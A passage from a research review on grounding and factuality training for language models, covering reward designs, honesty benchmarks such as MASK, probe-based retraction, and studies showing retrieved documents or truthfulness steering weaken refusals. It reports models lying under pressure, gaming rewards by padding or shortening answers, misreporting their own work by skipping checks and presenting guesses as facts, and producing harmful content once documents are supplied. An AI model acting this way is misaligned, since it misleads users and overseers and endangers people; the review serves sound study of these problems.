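T is the number of claims, and F is the number of supported claims. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. Llama-3.1-8B was trained with different weights λ and μ, and the results were averaged over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

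| Reward | λ | μ | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

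Without the relevance part of the reward, the model with the best precision and the second-highest number of supported claims had the lowest win rate. The weights determine whether padding an answer raises its reward. For example, adding 30 true but off-topic claims to an answer with ten true, relevant ones raises the first two parts of the reward by a total of 0.07 when λ is 0, 0.08 when λ is 0.01 and 0.20 when λ is 0.1. If the padding makes the answer lose its comparison with the original model's, the reward falls by μ, or 0.1. Padding then lowers the total reward at the two lower values of λ and raises it at the highest, which is also where the win rate drops below 50%.

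The 54.4% win rate does not show transfer from accuracy to helpfulness, because the reward included a very similar comparison. The precision-only run, which had a win rate of 43.5%, is a better guide to what accuracy training does by itself. Training on accuracy alone may also explain VeriScore's poor result on AlpacaEval, since Chen, Asai and colleagues describe checking claims for that reward but do not mention a relevance term. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also protects helpfulness, by combining its factual reward with a score from a general preference model and a penalty for excessive length.

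Controlling length alone is not enough to preserve helpfulness. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision but had lengths within about 10% of each other. It reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the model rewarded for precision and relevance, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

A model can also raise its reward by giving very short answers, and the binary reward is more vulnerable to this than a reward based on the share of correct claims. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the checker catches every error. An answer with five claims then has a 77% chance of containing no errors, compared with 36% for an answer with 20 claims. The binary reward therefore strongly favours the shorter answer, while the share-based reward favours neither, since the average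 share of correct claims is 95% for both.

The drift penalty had to be strong enough to keep answers informative. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tried different values of its weight, β, a value of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers and a lower AlpacaEval score, while 0.003 prevented this. They also tried turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a 50% threshold, which still reduced general performance. A binary score is therefore not enough protection. The check has to cover the whole answer, and training needs a separate safeguard to keep answers useful.

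### Rewarding what an answer should contain

A more direct approach is to specify the useful content. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist for every question. Two language models draft the points and a third merges them. Required points earn up to 80% of the checklist score, and optional points count only once the answer covers all the required ones. The paper's reward for support is stricter than the binary reward above. An answer earns it only if every factual sentence has support, so it loses the reward if it makes a claim that the source doesn't mention, even if the source doesn't contradict it.

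They trained the same models on the same 4,000 prompts and changed only the reward. The first three columns below show Qwen3-4B's results on questions about supplied documents, averaged over two automatic judges. The last column shows how often a judge preferred its creative writing to a fixed comparison model's.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist score | Factual sentences per answer | Creative writing win rate |
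|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 | 21% |
| Support only | 81% | 43% | 4.6 | 11% |
| Checklist only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 | 38% |
| Half support, half checklist | 61% | 72% | 13.8 | 18% |
| 50% support, 40% checklist, 10% preference | 58% | 75% | 15.4 | 29% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the model covered less of the question and wrote half as many factual sentences. Its win rate in creative writing also fell from 21% to 11%. This is a side effect, since creative writing has no source to follow and is unlike the factual questions in the training tests. Splitting the reward equally between the checklist and support, instead of using the checklist alone, cut the creative writing win rate from 38% to 18%. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason on DeepSeek's outputs, the same change cut it from 5.6%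 to 2.8%.

Wang and colleagues report that, averaged over four factual tests, rewarding support alone raised Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers from 21% to 41% and lowered its checklist score from 46% to 33%. About 70% of the drop in checklist score comes from one test, in which the model writes biographies from memory. Every trained version of Qwen3-4B scored below 5% on that test, including the one rewarded only for covering the checklist, so the reward for support can't be the only cause of the drop. The fall from 60% to 43% when the model was given documents is better evidence that rewarding support alone makes it less helpful.

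This reward may have done so much more damage than the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues partly because its rule about unsupported sentences is stricter. Wang and colleagues also used a learning rate three times as high, which lets each training step change the model more, and the settings they list include no drift penalty. In early runs with the DeepSeek-trained model, answers shrank so quickly that they had to add a penalty for very short ones. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across the two designs.

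The mixture in the last row beat the original model on every measure in the table, and it also improved both grounding and creative writing in the DeepSeek-trained model. These results show that a developer can improve grounding and helpfulness together. As with Meta's three-part reward, though, helpfulness improved because the training explicitly targeted it, not because grounding improved.

### Reruns by other teams

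Later studies found smaller differences between the two main rewards. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with both the binary reward and the three-part VeriScore reward. They define helpfulness as the number of supported claims in an answer divided by the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 1. Their main score is the harmonic mean of helpfulness and precision. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 after training with VeriScore and 65.8 after training with the binary reward. Llama-3.1-8B improved much more, from 61.5 to 68.0 with one reward and 68.1 with the other.

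This is partly because the definition gives credit for any supported claim, so the answer about immigration law would count as helpful, and a model that pads its answers isn't penalized. The measure therefore can't detect the damage that AlpacaEval showed.

The combined score should, however, rise for biographies if training removes most of the wrong claims and keeps the correct ones, because precision rises and helpfulness stays the same. For Qwen3-8B's biographies, it went only from 39.9 to 40.1 with the binary reward, so training in this rerun either removed far fewer errors or removed correct claims along with them. Differences in training prompts and graders could explain this, but the pattern of 8.8 and 8.6 correct claims may not be typical.

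The method that Luo and colleagues propose lets the model think freely and restricts only the final answer. The model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and learns to write its answer from the reliable steps. On Qwen3-8B this raised precision from 60% to 71% and the combined score from 65.6 to 69.1, with a moderate loss of supported claims. A model trained to decline whole questions when unsure scored only 30.2, since a refusal contains no supported claims at all. (Declining may still be the honest response, which this score does not consider.)

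Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods for improving factual accuracy and found no significant gain over the original model on shared tests, apart from one small improvement and an apparent gain that was an artefact of one-sentence answers. They also failed to reproduce the claim that the FLAME method does not reduce helpfulness, finding a win rate of 37.7% against the published 51.2%. Their version of Meta's three-part reward ran for only 11% of the original number of steps and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so it is weak evidence about the full procedure.

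Their relevance check bears more directly on helpfulness. When they stopped giving credit for claims that didn't address the request, precision on general factual questions fell by 11 to 15 points for every model that wrote long answers. For Llama-3.1-8B without any of this training, it fell from 62% to 49%. Assistants already pad their answers with true but irrelevant claims, and a reward that counts such claims as successes does not discourage this.

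## Does grounding training make models more honest?

Grounding training can remove false statements without making a model more honest, because a false statement may be a mistake rather than a lie. Suppose an assistant makes 30 false statements in 100 answers, of which 25 are mistakes and 5 are lies. Training that corrects 20 of the mistakes cuts the total to 10, but the assistant still tells 5 lies. An assistant can also become more honest without learning any new facts, for example by starting to admit what it doesn't know.

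Developers often blur the distinction between honesty and accuracy. Ren and colleagues cite a 2023 Anthropic model card that defined honesty tests as checks on whether a model gives accurate and factual information. Honesty also includes admitting ignorance, resisting pressure to lie and reporting one's own conduct truthfully. These behaviours need different tests, and the evidence on grounding is quite different for each.

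### Admitting ignorance

The clearest comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, although their main model, LLaMA2-Chat-13B, dates from 2023. They sort every answer as correct, wrong or a refusal, once before training and once after it, which gives nine combinations:

| Before training | Correct afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Declines afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Kept | Forgotten | Over-cautious |
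| Wrong | Gained | Imprudent | Prudent |
| Declined | Gained | Imprudent | Prudent |

The team calculates its prudence and over-conservativeness scores from these counts. New knowledge doesn't improve either score, so a model can't look more honest on them just by getting more questions right.

In their simplest method, Absolute, the model answers each training question ten times. If at least one reply is correct, the model trains on a correct reply; otherwise, it trains on an apology for not knowing. A second method adds a phrase stating how confident the model is. A third, Multisample, uses all ten replies but replaces the wrong ones with the apology, so the training data contains more apologies for questions the model gets wrong more often. For comparison, the team trained another copy on the same 8,000 questions but filled in the correct answer wherever the model didn't know it. The last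 column of the table covers 1,000 questions about scientific papers that the model could not have known.

| Training | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy | Declines unknowable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 73.7% | 0% |
| Correct answers only | 0% | 0% | 71.5% | 0% |
| None, but a prompt permits "I don't know" | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% | 28.9% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% | 34.2% |
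| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% | 79.9% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% | 86.2% |

The training run that used only correct answers is close to a compute-matched baseline for Absolute. It isn't grounding training, because it used no documents, but like Context-DPO and CANOE it always gave the model an answer to produce. The model never learned to decline, and it didn't become more accurate. On 1,000 questions that it almost certainly could answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 87.7%, compared with 95.9% for Absolute. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to guess, since about a quarter of the training answers were probably beyond its knowledge.

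Learning to decline barely reduced general helpfulness. On the 1,320 everyday requests, GPT-4 rated the original model 8.62 out of 10, the confidence version 8.61 and Multisample 8.56. These losses are much smaller than those from rewarding factual support alone, probably because learning to apologize for not knowing a trivia answer has little effect on how a model writes a song.

A newer method with a similar aim uses the word "honesty" very differently. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, sample six answers to each question and compute their semantic entropy:

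semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of answers with the meaning c. It is zero when all six answers mean the same thing. The method then labels the question:

| | All six answers mean the same | The answers differ in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | Has knowledge, honest | Has knowledge, not honest |
| None is correct | No knowledge, honest | No knowledge, not honest |

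A model that names the same wrong city six times therefore counts as honest, while one that wavers between the right city and a wrong one does not. This is partly reasonable, since a consistent error may be a sincere belief. But a model that keeps repeating a popular misconception, or something it made up, also counts as honest without ever admitting doubt.

FAITH adds the label to the prompt and trains with this reward:

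reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus a bonus or penalty of 1 or 2 points that depends on the label

The label is attached to the question, so the formula as written gives every answer to that question the same bonus, and only correctness can make one answer score higher than another. Finally, a separately trained model revises the answer using Wikipedia passages.

With FAITH, Llama3-8B's average truthfulness score across three sets of questions rose to 45.7%, from 41.0% with prompting alone and 38.2% after ordinary SFT. The score counts correct answers to questions within the model's knowledge and refusals of questions outside it, as a share of all questions. The gain seems to come almost entirely from correct answers. On TriviaQA, the truthfulness score is about 72% of the share of known questions answered correctly, both for FAITH and for Dong and colleagues' Context-DPO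 baseline. Frequent refusals of unknown questions should have broken this fixed ratio. FAITH appears to help a model answer known questions correctly, which is useful, but these results aren't evidence that the model declines unknown ones more often.

Models learn to admit ignorance when some of their training examples reward it. Models trained for accuracy without such examples still never admitted ignorance, and training only on passages that contained the answer made some models more willing to answer when the passage didn't contain it.

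### Resisting pressure to lie

Yang and colleagues leave lying out on purpose. They assume that a model generally doesn't give a wrong answer when it knows the right one, unless someone prompts it to or puts it in a special situation. The MASK benchmark, which has 1,500 examples, is about those situations. Each example centres on a simple proposition, such as whether visitors can see living woolly mammoths at the San Diego Zoo, and the test has three steps:

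1. The testers ask the model about the proposition neutrally, three times, and often add related questions. If the replies conflict, they record that the model has no belief.
2. They send a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. For the mammoths, it might ask for a brochure that sells tickets to the enclosure.
3. Another language model works out which version of the proposition each reply asserts, and a program compares the statement under pressure with the belief.

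A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, and one that matches it counts as honest. Evasive replies and cases where the model has no belief count as neither. The benchmark avoids prompts that present "new evidence", because a model might reasonably revise its belief in response. It also counts only explicit falsehoods, so a model can mislead by leaving something out and still pass.

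Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, although highly capable models tended to hold correct beliefs more than 70% of the time. Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The negative correlation probably exaggerates how much less honest larger models are, because the honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, which gives a model credit for propositions on which it has no stable belief. Suppose a small model has no stable belief on 40 of 100 propositions, lies about 30 and is honest about 30. It scores 70%. A large model that has a belief on all 100 and lies about 50 scores 50%, yet both models lie about half of the propositions on which they have a belief. Larger models do give more consistent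 answers, so this matters in practice. When a reader raised a similar objection, Ren and colleagues replied that an appendix gives a version of the score that excludes the no-belief cases. It is safer to conclude that scale made models more accurate and that there is no sign it made them more honest.

Scores have risen a lot since then. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples and covers mostly 2025 models, they range from about 42% to 96%. DeepSeek V3 scores 44.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.3% and Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning on, 95.3%. A model that scores 96% tells the truth less often than that, since evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of cases. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which charts results from a 2026 Anthropic system card, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

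Grounding is an unlikely explanation for this rise, because developers now train against lying directly. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), a language model judges how severe any bad behaviour is during training, including deception, and the training process lowers the reward accordingly. The company had reason to try. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, its 2025 coding model Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the 50% limit in the company's own safety framework. (Comparisons between companies are shaky, because xAI modified the benchmark and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists another variant, MASK-Rectified.)

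Two simpler methods also made models more honest without teaching them any facts. Ren and colleagues added a system prompt asking for honest and truthful answers, which raised Llama-2-7B's honesty score by about 12 points and Llama-2-13B's by about nine. They also trained small add-on weights that push a model's internal activity towards the pattern it shows when told to be honest. This raised the scores by about seven and 13 points, respectively, but the models still lied often with either method.

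Grounding training might help with part of this test. In 27% of Scale Labs' examples, the system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else, so a model with a strong habit of reporting what its sources say could do better. But it could just as easily follow the instruction to mislead, since the facts and the instruction come from the same prompt. Dong and colleagues tested only factual questions, and neither they nor Yang and colleagues measured lying under pressure. The best-supported view is that resistance to pressure is a separate trait, which developers have improved by training or prompting for it.

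### Taking back a false claim

Grounding comes closer to honesty when a model learns to withdraw its own false claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to do this using probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The system works as follows:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's long answers, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. Both learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with access to web search.
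2. When the second probe flags a claim, a separate prompt asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct it, and to write a suitable note.
3. Two further probes estimate whether a retraction or a correction has dealt with the error. The reward multiplies that estimate by scores for readability and for staying on topic.
4. RL makes high-scoring notes more likely. During training, the probes use the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the trained model to learn to fool them.

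The system reduced hallucinations by 58% when it chose the best of 32 notes for each flagged claim. Ten percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting the notes into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which seems to make the rest of the answer more careful. The last 13 came from the notes fixing or retracting errors. An untrained Gemma with the same monitor and inserted notes reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so the monitor and notes account for about half of the total reduction.

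The ten-point improvement is the most interesting result for transfer because it remains when the monitor is off. Training the model to take back claims made its first drafts more accurate. This wasn't because it wrote less, since it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before. Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on most of ten standard tests stayed within about a point, though MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell by two. The comparison is with the original model, not a compute-matched baseline. Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final grades, though Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand.

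Much of this retraction behaviour looks like a format that Gemma has learned to fill in, rather than honesty. An outside probe determines when Gemma should reconsider, and the prompt supplies the three options. The training also steers corrections and retractions towards a ratio of 60 to 40, so the balance between them partly reflects a quota. The two reward probes cover retracting and correcting a claim but not maintaining it. This could matter because around one in seven flagged claims was not a hallucination, according to Gemini, and Gemma could learn to apologise whenever a claim is questioned, even if the claim is true.

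However, there is real information behind the format. When untrained Gemma wrote 256 notes for each flagged claim, the probes picked a successful note nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma did when it graded the notes in words. Gemma's internal activity evidently contained better information about which notes were successful than Gemma could express. If training moves some of that information into what the model writes, this is a step towards honesty, though a limited one. The monitor caught 56% of hallucinations and Gemma mishandled 42% of those, so about a third of all hallucinations were fixed or retracted.

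A better test would count the model's spontaneous retractions with the monitor off, then question the model about claims it represents as true, which an honest model would defend. Neither result would show whether the model also retracts a lie told under pressure, and none of the ten standard tests covers lying.

### Questions that nobody can check

All of this training requires someone who can tell which answers are right. Alignment researchers disagree about whether honesty learned this way would extend to questions that people can't check, such as whether an AI system's own safety research is sound.

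One proposed experiment uses a model that has learned English and French from ordinary text, and trainers who speak only English. With a dictionary and a textbook, the trainers can reward correct answers about French vocabulary and grammar, but they can't judge answers about tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad. The model has learned a good deal about tone from predicting French text, so after training, bilingual speakers grade its answers about tone to test whether it reports what it has learned.

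At least two policies fit the training equally well: reporting what the model internally represents, and saying whatever the trainers would accept. They give the same answers on vocabulary and grammar but can differ on tone, and the rewards so far don't favor the honest policy.

Even optimists doubt that training on vocabulary and grammar would be enough by itself. They would add a reward for plausible and consistent answers about tone. Trainers could reject irrelevant replies, compare the claimed tone with the literal meaning, and ask about the same phrase in several contexts. Each check makes it harder for false answers to pass, so truthful answers may eventually become the easiest way to pass them all. Sceptics reply that rewarding plausibility produces plausible answers, whether or not they are true, and that models of any accuracy could pass the same checks. They put more hope in using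 AI to help people check answers to hard questions, by breaking the questions into parts or setting out the arguments on both sides.

A good result would also be hard to interpret. Training on correct answers can teach a model what people mean by "tone", which improves its ability but not its honesty. A model could also succeed by imitating the honest answers about French that appear all over the internet, but imitation wouldn't help with questions that no human has answered.

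The older experimental evidence favours the sceptics. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another, in 69 pairings. When the change was large but straightforward, such as from easy puzzles to hard ones or from English to Spanish, a 30-billion-parameter Llama model correctly judged 85% of the examples within its ability. Other pairings tested whether the model had learned to follow instructions or only a habit that usually goes with it, such as preferring familiar-sounding text. On these it scored 53%, about the same as guessing, and larger models did no better. Reward models trained on generic instructions, such as a request for a healthy grocery list, did poorly on TruthfulQA, where the popular answer is often false.

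Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models had learned to favour personas that resemble internet text. Methods that used the models' internal representations did somewhat better but still failed often. These are old models that judge answers instead of writing them, so today's assistants may generalise better. Still, the experiment shows that success on harder versions of a task is weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule. An assistant that stays accurate on harder document questions may likewise have learned to match its answers to documents, which doesn't help when there is no document.

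### Reporting its own conduct

A model's account of its own work is often uncheckable in this sense, because the user didn't watch the model do it. For example, if an assistant says it ran the tests, the user can't look that up in an encyclopaedia.

Models can sometimes say truthfully whether they lied when asked. Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's replies to the pressure prompts with a question designed to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role. GPT-4o's answers about whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. But this was a direct question about a statement still in the conversation, asked after GPT-4o had already told the lie.

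Strong models still misreport without such a question. The *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 real sessions in which its own staff used Claude Mythos 5. In the failures described, the model repeatedly skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. An earlier model in the same line, Mythos Preview, had scored 95.4% on MASK, so a model may resist pressure well and still report carelessly, though nobody has published measurements of both for the same version.

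None of the grounding methods above trains this behaviour. Gemma's retractions come closest, but they concern facts about the world, not the model's own actions. Developers could extend grounding to a model's reports of its actions by using the action log as the source and penalising any report that contradicts it. They could then check this part of honesty, at least for actions the log records.

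## Does grounding make models safer?

Giving a model documents often makes it more likely to answer harmful requests, even when the documents are harmless. Training a model to be faithful to its sources might have the same effect, the opposite effect or none. No known study has trained a model this way and then measured whether it still refuses harmful requests.

The available evidence comes from two other kinds of experiment. In one, researchers add documents to a model without changing its weights. In the other, they change the model itself, either by training it to search or by making it more truthful. (The reverse effect, in which safety training leads models to alter their sources silently, is the subject of Zahraei and colleagues.)

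### Adding documents to an unchanged model

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a Bloomberg study, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered first from memory, then when told to use only the five most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and then when allowed to use both. An automatic classifier judged whether the answers were safe. Eight models gave far more unsafe answers when they had the paragraphs, whether or not they could also use their own knowledge. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

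Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this. Two automatic judges agreed that 5.3% of the retrieved sets included a harmful answer to the question. The table shows how often some of the models answered unsafely, grouped by what the search found.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
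| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Safe documents accounted for 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. The last column exaggerates the effect of unsafe documents because it covers a different mix of questions. The search found unsafe documents mostly for questions about malware.

Gemma-7B looks like an exception, but it probably stayed safe because it was bad at using documents. It declined 22% of harmless questions even when the documents contained the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better example of a safe model, since it declined only 4% of the harmless questions and answered 78% of them correctly.

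Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five models a search tool and let them decide when to use it. These are the shares of 200 unsafe prompts that each model refused:

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 81% | 79% |
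| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% |

Every model refused less often with retrieval, but the web was not consistently worse than Wikipedia. A refusal rate can fall without the answers becoming very harmful. On a five-point safety scale, where 5 is safest, Llama's average fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 with Wikipedia and to 4.88 with the web. Qwen's fell further, to 4.27 with Wikipedia and 4.14 with the web. The study's refusal rate also covers questions about social groups, such as whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence. A model that answers this question with published statistics lowers its refusal rate, but many users would prefer that answer to a refusal.

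Yu and colleagues also report that agents with retrieval are often less safe than "uncensored" models without retrieval, which other developers had altered to refuse less. This comparison is weak because the uncensored Llama and Gemma still refused 79% and 75% of the unsafe prompts in the table.

Adding Wikipedia reduced refusals less in larger models. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, refused 99% of the unsafe prompts without Wikipedia and 68% with it. The 27-billion-parameter version went from 100% to 94%. On a harder set of harmful tasks for web agents, refusals fell by 58 points in the smaller model and 21 points in the larger one.

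### How safe documents lead to unsafe answers

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models wrote from safe documents, and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used the information for a different purpose. Given a passage on why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, one model wrote a speech promoting denial. In other cases, the model added harmful details from memory, despite instructions to use only the documents.

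Their explanation is that safety training mostly covers direct questions without documents. Summarising sources is a different task, and a model may not refuse a request it handles as a summary. Once it starts answering, it draws on any information it has. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They found that a single retrieved document caused most of the drop in Llama's refusals. Using a search tool that found 50% of the relevant documents instead of 17% did not make the model less safe.

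Reminders about safety only partly reversed the change. When Yu and colleagues told the Wikipedia agents to consider ethical and legal concerns, Llama's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts recovered from 86% to 97%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 85% to 76%.

None of this shows whether the model responds to the documents' subject, their length, or just the instruction to use them. Finding out would require asking the model the same questions with different documents.

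### Separating the subject from the answer

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, did this with 346 harmful questions and five open models. They chose the documents themselves, so the quality of a search tool could not affect the results. Each model answered every question under four conditions:

- **No documents:** the model answers from memory.
- **Random documents:** the model gets harmless articles on unrelated subjects, which shows the effect of extra text and the instruction to rely on it.
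- **On-topic documents:** the articles concern the subject of the question but don't contain the answer, which adds the effect of the subject.
- **Answer included:** the model gets an article with the harmful information, which adds the effect of having the answer.

The match is imperfect, because the model received one article in the last condition and usually three in the two before it.

The table gives the share of responses that contained the specific harmful information in a reference answer. This measures accuracy. Responses were judged harmful at lower rates, partly because some accurate responses described historical events.

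| Model | No documents | Random | On-topic | Answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Having the answer in the documents had by far the largest effect. Random documents produced the safest responses, so length alone can't explain the results. But this safety is partly accidental. When Phi-4 was asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents and given no documents, it refused because the request was dangerous. When it was given random documents about gardening, it replied only that they didn't cover the subject, which suggests that it might have answered if they had.

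On-topic documents had mixed effects. A response counted as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges flagged it. By that measure, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe with on-topic documents as without any, or safer. Phi was slightly less safe, and Qwen was clearly less safe. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the requested information about a chemical weapon, then gave its own guidance. This change in Qwen barely shows in the accuracy table, because the table gives no credit for harmful information that differs from the reference answer.

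These results partly contradict the Bloomberg study, in which safe documents made most models less safe. They also only partly support its conclusion that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. Phi was the safest with and without documents, but Qwen went from third safest without documents to least safe with on-topic ones.

The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested eight open models on 320 harmful requests, with and without related web pages. The related pages raised the share of responses that were at least partly harmful from 28.7% to 47.1%, and the average harm score from 1.80 to 2.66 on a five-point scale where 5 is most harmful. With pages on unrelated subjects, the average was 1.72, so the increase depended on the pages being relevant.

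Even pages with warnings against the harmful behaviour raised the average to 2.25. In one case, a page of evacuation advice for fire wardens led a model to write a bomb threat it had otherwise refused to write. The pages often lacked the harmful details, and hiding words specific to the subject made models refuse again. Nawal and colleagues infer that relevant pages prompt the model to use harmful knowledge it already has.

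But four of their eight models belong to the Qwen family. With pages that warned against the behaviour, harm scores rose by an average of 0.7 points for the Qwen models and only 0.2 for the others. Results are also similar for the three models included in both studies. Scores rose by 0.93 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B, and fell by 0.05 for Gemma-3-12B. On-topic documents therefore seem to be a serious problem for some models and a minor one for others. Among the closed models in the same study, scores rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models.

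Timing also affected the score, which averaged 2.66 when a model fetched the page after reading the harmful request and 2.44 when it fetched the same page before seeing the request. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has acted on it.

We can only guess from these patterns how training for faithfulness would affect safety. A model that never went beyond its documents could not add harmful details from memory, so it should be safer when the documents lack the answer to a harmful request. It should be less safe when they contain the answer, unless it has also learned to refuse. Training only on answerable questions, which made some models less willing to decline, could remove the accidental protection that random documents gave Phi. Nobody has tested these predictions.

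### Training a model to search

The closest experiment to the missing one is *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2025), which compared a plain model, the same model with a search tool, and a version trained with RL to answer correctly using the tool. For each ordinary question, the trained version earned a point if its final answer exactly matched the correct one. The reward didn't depend on whether the answer agreed with the retrieved pages, so the model was trained for accuracy rather than faithfulness.

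Adding the tool raised the rate of harmful responses to up to twice the plain model's rate. After the training, it was up to three times the plain model's rate. Some of the increase therefore seems to come from the training and not just from the documents, although the highest figures may not come from the same model or test. Models were also much more likely to give a harmful response when their own search queries were unsafe. This suggests one way the damage occurs, since a reward for finding answers encourages direct queries, whatever the subject.

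Zhan and colleagues prevented most of this by mixing harmful requests into the training and scoring them differently:

- A safe response earned one to four points, depending on how much legitimate help it gave.
- An unsafe response lost points.
- Each search query earned a bonus if it was safe and a penalty if it was not.

In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced harmful responses by more than 90% across three sets of harmful requests. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of the version trained only for correct answers. As with helpfulness, the developers preserved safety by rewarding it directly.

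Training for search doesn't always reduce refusals. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found that refusal scores on plain harmful requests differed by less than a point between trained and untrained models. The trained and untrained versions scored 92.5 and 91.8 out of 100 for Qwen, and 97.1 and 96.2 for Llama.

### Pushing a model towards the truth

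Changing a model to make it more truthful can weaken its refusals, at least when the change is large. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tested two published techniques that adjust a model's internal activity to favour true answers. Both raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on TruthfulQA but also made the model comply with more harmful requests.

They then looked for a simpler version of the same effect by identifying a pattern of internal activity associated with wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions and pushing the model away from it with increasing strength. The last two columns show how often the model gave unsafe responses to two standard sets of harmful requests, according to an automatic classifier.

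| Push | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards wrong answers, strength 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Away from wrong answers, strength 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Strength 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Strength 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| Strength 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| Strength 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

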